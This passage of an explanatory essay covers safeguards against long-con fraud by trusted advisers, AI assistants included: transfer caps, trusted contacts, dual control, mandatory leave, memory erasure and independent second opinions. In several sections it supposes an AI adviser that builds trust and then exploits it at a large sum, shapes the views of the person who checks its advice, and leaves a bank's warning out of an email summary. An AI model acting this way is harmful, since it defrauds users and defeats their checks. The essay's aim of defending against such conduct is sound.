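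An attacker's obvious response is to pose as several recipients. The surveyor's contact could tell him to pay a trading platform, then a tax office and then a lawyer, with the same people behind all three. If the cap counted each payee separately, he could lose $10,000 to each. Counting all new payees together would be safer. Victims often turn to another bank when their own refuses a payment, so the cap should apply to the account that holds the savings, since the money has to leave that account first.

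The attacker could also settle for $10,000 and move on to someone else. An AI that talks to thousands of people at once could do this easily, so a cap limits each victim's loss but not necessarily the number of victims. The average British romance fraud in 2025 cost £6,200, or a little over $8,000, so the cap would not affect a typical case. The cap's main use is to prevent ruinous losses.

Honest customers would need a check the first time they pay a large sum to a builder, a car dealer or a solicitor. Most people would probably face this nuisance only a few times a decade. A worse problem is that they may need the check at an awkward moment, such as the day before they complete a house purchase. There seem to be no trials of cumulative caps against fraud, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic, and it is hard to say how many customers would accept such a cap.

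Guardians can cap access and authority as well as money. They could let an AI assistant prepare payments but never send them, or read email but never reset a password, no matter how long it has served well. The politician in the infrastructure story could have adopted a rule against dismissing any adviser, human or AI, on evidence supplied only by the adviser making the accusation.

### Limits that grow with acquaintance

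Relaxing a limit as people get to know each other gives an attacker a reason to wait. Long firm fraudsters exploit suppliers who do this.

Suppose a bank lets a customer send a payee up to $100 for each day the two have dealt with each other. If the risk of detection is an attacker's only reason to hurry, the attacker does best to ask for the money after 1/*h* days, where *h* is the daily detection hazard. The calculation is the same as for trust that builds gradually.

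| Detection hazard per day | Best day to ask | Limit on that day | Expected take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $10,000 | $3,700 |
| 0.5% | 200 | $20,000 | $7,400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $37,000 |

When detection is worse, the attacker waits longer and the victim can lose more. With a flat cap of $10,000, the attacker has no reason to wait once the victim is willing to send that much.

Employers also tend to trust people more the longer they have known them. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster had been there for less than a year and $200,000 when they had been there for more than ten. Some of this must reflect seniority, because frauds by owners and executives cost about nine times as much as those by ordinary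 employees. But promotion is one way organisations give more power to people they have known for a long time. A clean record was not much of a safeguard either, since 88% of the fraudsters had never been charged with fraud.

A guardian should raise a cap only after an independent check of the investment or the payee, not because time has passed without trouble. A patient attacker will then try to pass the check or influence whoever carries it out.

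### Someone the adviser did not choose

Scammers tell victims to keep their investments secret because outsiders often see what the victim can't. Organisations also rely on outsiders to discover fraud. Tips exposed the fraud in 43% of the cases ACFE collected, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and vendors.

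American brokerages ask customers to name a trusted contact, in an attempt to involve such a person before the money goes. According to FINRA's *Senior Investors and Trusted Contact Persons*, firms must make a reasonable effort to get a name from every individual customer, and it criticises firms that ask only older ones. The contact cannot trade or act on the customer's behalf, according to Mondaq's *Regulators Urge Investors To Provide A Trusted Contact To Brokers*, so they don't get access to the account, but they can't block a payment either.

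ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023) reports that only 38% of people surveyed in December 2022 had named a trusted contact. FINRA recommends asking customers who their trusted contact is, instead of whether they would like to name one. Some customers will have nobody to name, and they may be the ones who most need a trusted contact. InvestmentNews' *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says* (2025) describes a study of 905 fraud victims that points to isolation as one of the things scammers exploit.

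It isn't clear how much money trusted contacts save. Comparing customers who have one with customers who don't would be misleading, because people with a close friend or relative to name are probably safer anyway. A brokerage firm could instead randomly assign customers to one of the two ways of asking and compare their fraud losses a few years later. If the better question led many more people to name someone, lower losses in that group would be good evidence that trusted contacts help.

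A warning from a trusted person can still fail. Financial Planning's *Seniors more at risk of losing fortunes than previously thought* describes a woman who had been a client of an Ohio advisory firm for over 30 years. When its staff warned her against taking out her money, she refused to discuss it and kept asking for withdrawals. Her adviser had known her for decades and could see that something was wrong, but he had no power to refuse her requests. The firm eventually ended the relationship and alerted the company that held her assets, which also stopped working with her.

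A second signature would have given him that power. Under dual control, two people must approve a payment, so an attacker has to deceive both. If the attacker has an independent 30% chance of deceiving each person, both approve 9% of the time. But if the second person goes along with 80% of what the first approves, both approve 24% of the time. Most of the protection depends on the second person judging the payment independently.

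Dual control inconveniences honest users more than a trusted contact does. Payments have to wait while the co-signer is on holiday, and someone who wants to give money to a new partner may have to justify it to a disapproving son. The co-signer can also misuse their power, and FINRA warns that some caregivers and family members exploit older people's trust for their own gain. A second signature therefore makes more sense for emptying a retirement account than for ordinary spending.

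### When the second person trusts the adviser too

Requiring a second person does not always seriously hinder a determined fraudster, because the two may collude. Nearly half of ACFE's cases involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that people who work together find it easier to get around controls. But larger frauds may also need more people, and the data exclude frauds that a second signature prevented, so the figures don't show that dual control is useless.

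Many of those accomplices presumably knew what they were doing, but in a long con the second person can be sincere. Over three months, the surveyor's contact could also have exchanged friendly messages with the daughter, praised her care for her father and helped her with a tax form. When the bank rang her about the payment, she would say she knew the man and he was very kind, so the contact would have shaped both opinions the bank heard.

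Attackers can also influence who the second person is. Brokers in the United States need their firm's approval to become a customer's beneficiary or hold a customer's power of attorney. FINRA has caught brokers trying to avoid this rule by having customers name the broker's spouse or another relative. A fraudster could similarly suggest that the surveyor replace his worried daughter with a more relaxed friend. The surveyor should therefore name his contact before he meets any adviser, and the bank should tell the old contact whenever he names a new one.

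The same AI assistant may influence both a person and whoever checks that person's decisions, without either of them noticing. If a daughter asks the assistant that advised her father whether its advice is sound, she does not get an independent opinion. She may not get one from a human financial adviser either, if he uses that assistant to prepare his reports. A guardian who knows which systems each person relies on can at least avoid counting the same opinion twice.

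An independent check also needs a channel that the adviser does not control. A customer who wants to confirm that a fund exists should ring the number on an old bank statement or type the regulator's address into a browser, not follow a link from the adviser. Checking is harder when an assistant handles the customer's email, because it could write the question to the bank and leave the bank's warning out of its summary of the reply. A phone call avoids that problem and takes little effort. The customer should make the call, because a call protects much less if the manipulator can place it and imitate a familiar voice.

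### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks have long protected themselves by making trusted employees take time away from work. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised October 2025) recommends that banks keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfer, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks.

The guidance sets a minimum length for the absence and leaves each bank to decide which jobs are risky enough to require one. Employees may not work remotely during it, somebody else must do their daily work, and they must stay away long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve's reason is that most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation manual, quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, adds that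 an embezzler usually has to be there to alter records and to answer questions from customers and colleagues.

ACFE's figures fit this explanation. In organisations that required job rotation or leave, the median fraud cost $65,000 and lasted 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months elsewhere. The few fraudsters who refused to take holidays caused a median loss of $250,000, more than twice the figure for all cases. But these are only correlations. Large organisations are four times as likely as small ones to have such a policy, and they usually have other controls too.

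Better evidence comes from a bank in Argentina that recommended moving loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied the officers' monthly risk ratings of the companies they lent to. By the end of the second year, the ratings had become too optimistic. Companies rated 2 on a five-point scale were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 (the safest), after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a successor might soon take over, the difference was 28 percentage points, so the officers had evidently known more than they were reporting.

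The officers had good reason to hide bad news, and then to reveal it before somebody else did. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies, but the damage to their career was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the problem. Ratings also improved when the bank ended up not moving the officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Ratings that a computer calculated from the companies' accounts showed no such pattern.

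Laboratory experiments on bribery suggest that changing partners also weakens corrupt relationships. In Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, bribers paid smaller bribes and officials made fewer bad decisions when players met a new partner in every round. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. These experiments are weaker evidence about long cons, because both players knew they were making a corrupt deal, whereas the surveyor thinks he has a friend.

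Rotation can make honest work worse. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examined one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. Loans made in an officer's last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans made in the last month were 22% more likely. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so nobody could tell whether the old officer had chosen badly or the new one had neglected the loan. The researchers conclude that both officers made less effort. In Argentina, successors could check much of what the previous officer had done.

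A fraudster who knows the date of a handover can prepare by tidying the records, recruiting the replacement or taking the money first. Taking the money early may be an improvement if the deadline forces the fraudster to ask before the victim fully trusts them and a cumulative cap already applies. Surprise makes preparation harder. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted 8 months in organisations with surprise audits and 16 months in those without, the largest difference for any control.

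Compulsory leave would help the surveyor only if somebody took over for him. If he just stopped writing to his contact for two weeks, that would be another cooling-off delay, and he might miss the contact more. A bank's rule works because the replacement opens the files and answers the phone. For the surveyor, his daughter or a paid adviser would deal with the contact and the trading platform for two weeks, and try to withdraw some money. If the platform then demanded a fee or stalled, they would learn more than he could by waiting.

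### An adviser that forgets

With an AI adviser, a guardian can go further than compulsory leave and erase its memory. Some people argue that an AI that starts every conversation afresh can't cultivate anyone, because it doesn't know what the person confided last week, how much they trust it or which story it told them. This would seriously hamper a romance scam, which requires keeping an invented life consistent for months. Erasing the memory works only if the guardian controls every place where the AI could keep notes, which might include the person's own documents and email. A family or an employer can choose an assistant that keeps no memory, but the surveyor's daughter can't erase the memory of a stranger on her father's phone.

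Users still remember earlier conversations after the chatbot's memory is erased. That may be why, in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness grew about as fast when the chatbot had no memory as when it had one. Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness also rose at about the same rate in both cases, so erasing its memory may not make it much less useful to honest users at first. The loss would presumably be greater for an assistant that helps with taxes than for one that discusses relationships.

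The trial did find weak evidence that erasing an AI's memory would make it less influential. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a test at the end, and the amount they disclosed about themselves grew faster over the week. Both effects were small, and the researchers treated them as exploratory and did not correct for the number of things they had tested.

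An AI might be able to run a long con without a plan or any memory of earlier conversations. Suppose its rule in every conversation is to give good advice unless a large sum is at stake and the person seems ready to act on what it says. After a year of good answers, the person trusts it, and when they ask where to put their retirement savings, the AI can tell from the question alone that it is time to exploit that trust. The enemy in Sobel's model behaves the same way, except that here only the victim needs to remember the earlier conversations. Whether any AI would develop such a rule is unknown, but erasing its memory would not prevent it.

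Changing advisers fails for a similar reason if the new adviser is a copy of the same model, because the copy would probably follow the same rule and give the same bad answer. It also lacks the loan officer's motive to expose a predecessor, since it has the same aim and gains nothing by doing so. A model from a different company is a better choice, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may share a mistake even when neither is hostile.

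How the person asks for a second opinion also matters. If the surveyor pastes in the first adviser's recommendation and asks whether it is sound, the second system reads the most persuasive case the first could make. He should instead describe his age, savings and needs, ask what it would suggest, and only then compare the two answers. If he does this every few months, at times he picks himself and sometimes about small matters, the first adviser can't predict which answers he will check. But many people would find this tedious, and honest advisers will often disagree about investments, so he may end up more confused.

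### Moving retirement savings

Suppose a retired teacher has $300,000 in an American brokerage account. An AI assistant has handled her bills and taxes for a year without any mistake that she knows of. It now recommends moving $240,000 into a private lending fund she has never heard of. She can't tell whether the assistant is honest, and she can infer little from its good record about how it behaves when so much money is at stake.

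Her most useful protections are the ones she set up before she began to trust the assistant, because if she were choosing them now, she might well ask it what they should be. When she opened the account, she named her daughter as her trusted contact. She also capped transfers to new recipients at $10,000, a limit that only an independent check can lift, and let the assistant see the account but not move money.

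She should next find out whether the money has to leave her brokerage account. If she can buy the fund there in her own name, a bad recommendation could still lose money, but nobody could disappear with it. If the fund asks her to wire the money to its own account, she should send nothing until she has finished the other checks. A $10,000 trial investment would be a poor substitute for those checks, because a patient fraudster would pay her a good return on it.

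Then she should look up the fund and its managers on the regulator's website and phone the brokerage firm, using addresses and numbers that did not come from the assistant. This might take an hour, and it could expose a crude fraud before she pays anyone for advice. If these checks turn up no problems, she should get a second opinion from a different AI system and from a human adviser who charges a fixed fee and earns no commission. She should find that adviser herself and describe her circumstances before mentioning the recommendation.

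Next, her daughter should see the recipient's name and the amount in the original documents, not in the assistant's summary, and should not ask the same assistant for advice. A delay is useful here because it gives everyone time to finish.

Some risk remains even if she does all this. Suppose a fraudulent fund gets past her own search 30% of the time, past the human adviser 30% of the time and past her daughter half the time. If the three checks are independent, it gets past all of them 4.5% of the time. If her daughter simply accepts the adviser's opinion, that rises to 9%. If the adviser also relies on the same AI and approves 80% of what it recommends, it rises to 24%. These percentages are invented, but they show why keeping the checks separate matters more than adding another one.

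A patient attacker could also recommend a real fund that is bad for her instead of stealing her money. The fund would appear in the register, the money would stay in her name, and her advisers might see the choice as a matter of taste. If the $240,000 earned 4% a year instead of 5%, she would have about $111,000 less after 20 years. Neither a cap on transfers nor a second signature would prevent this. A new adviser who reviewed the account every year might notice if he compared her returns with those of an ordinary index fund, rather than with what the assistant had told her to expect.
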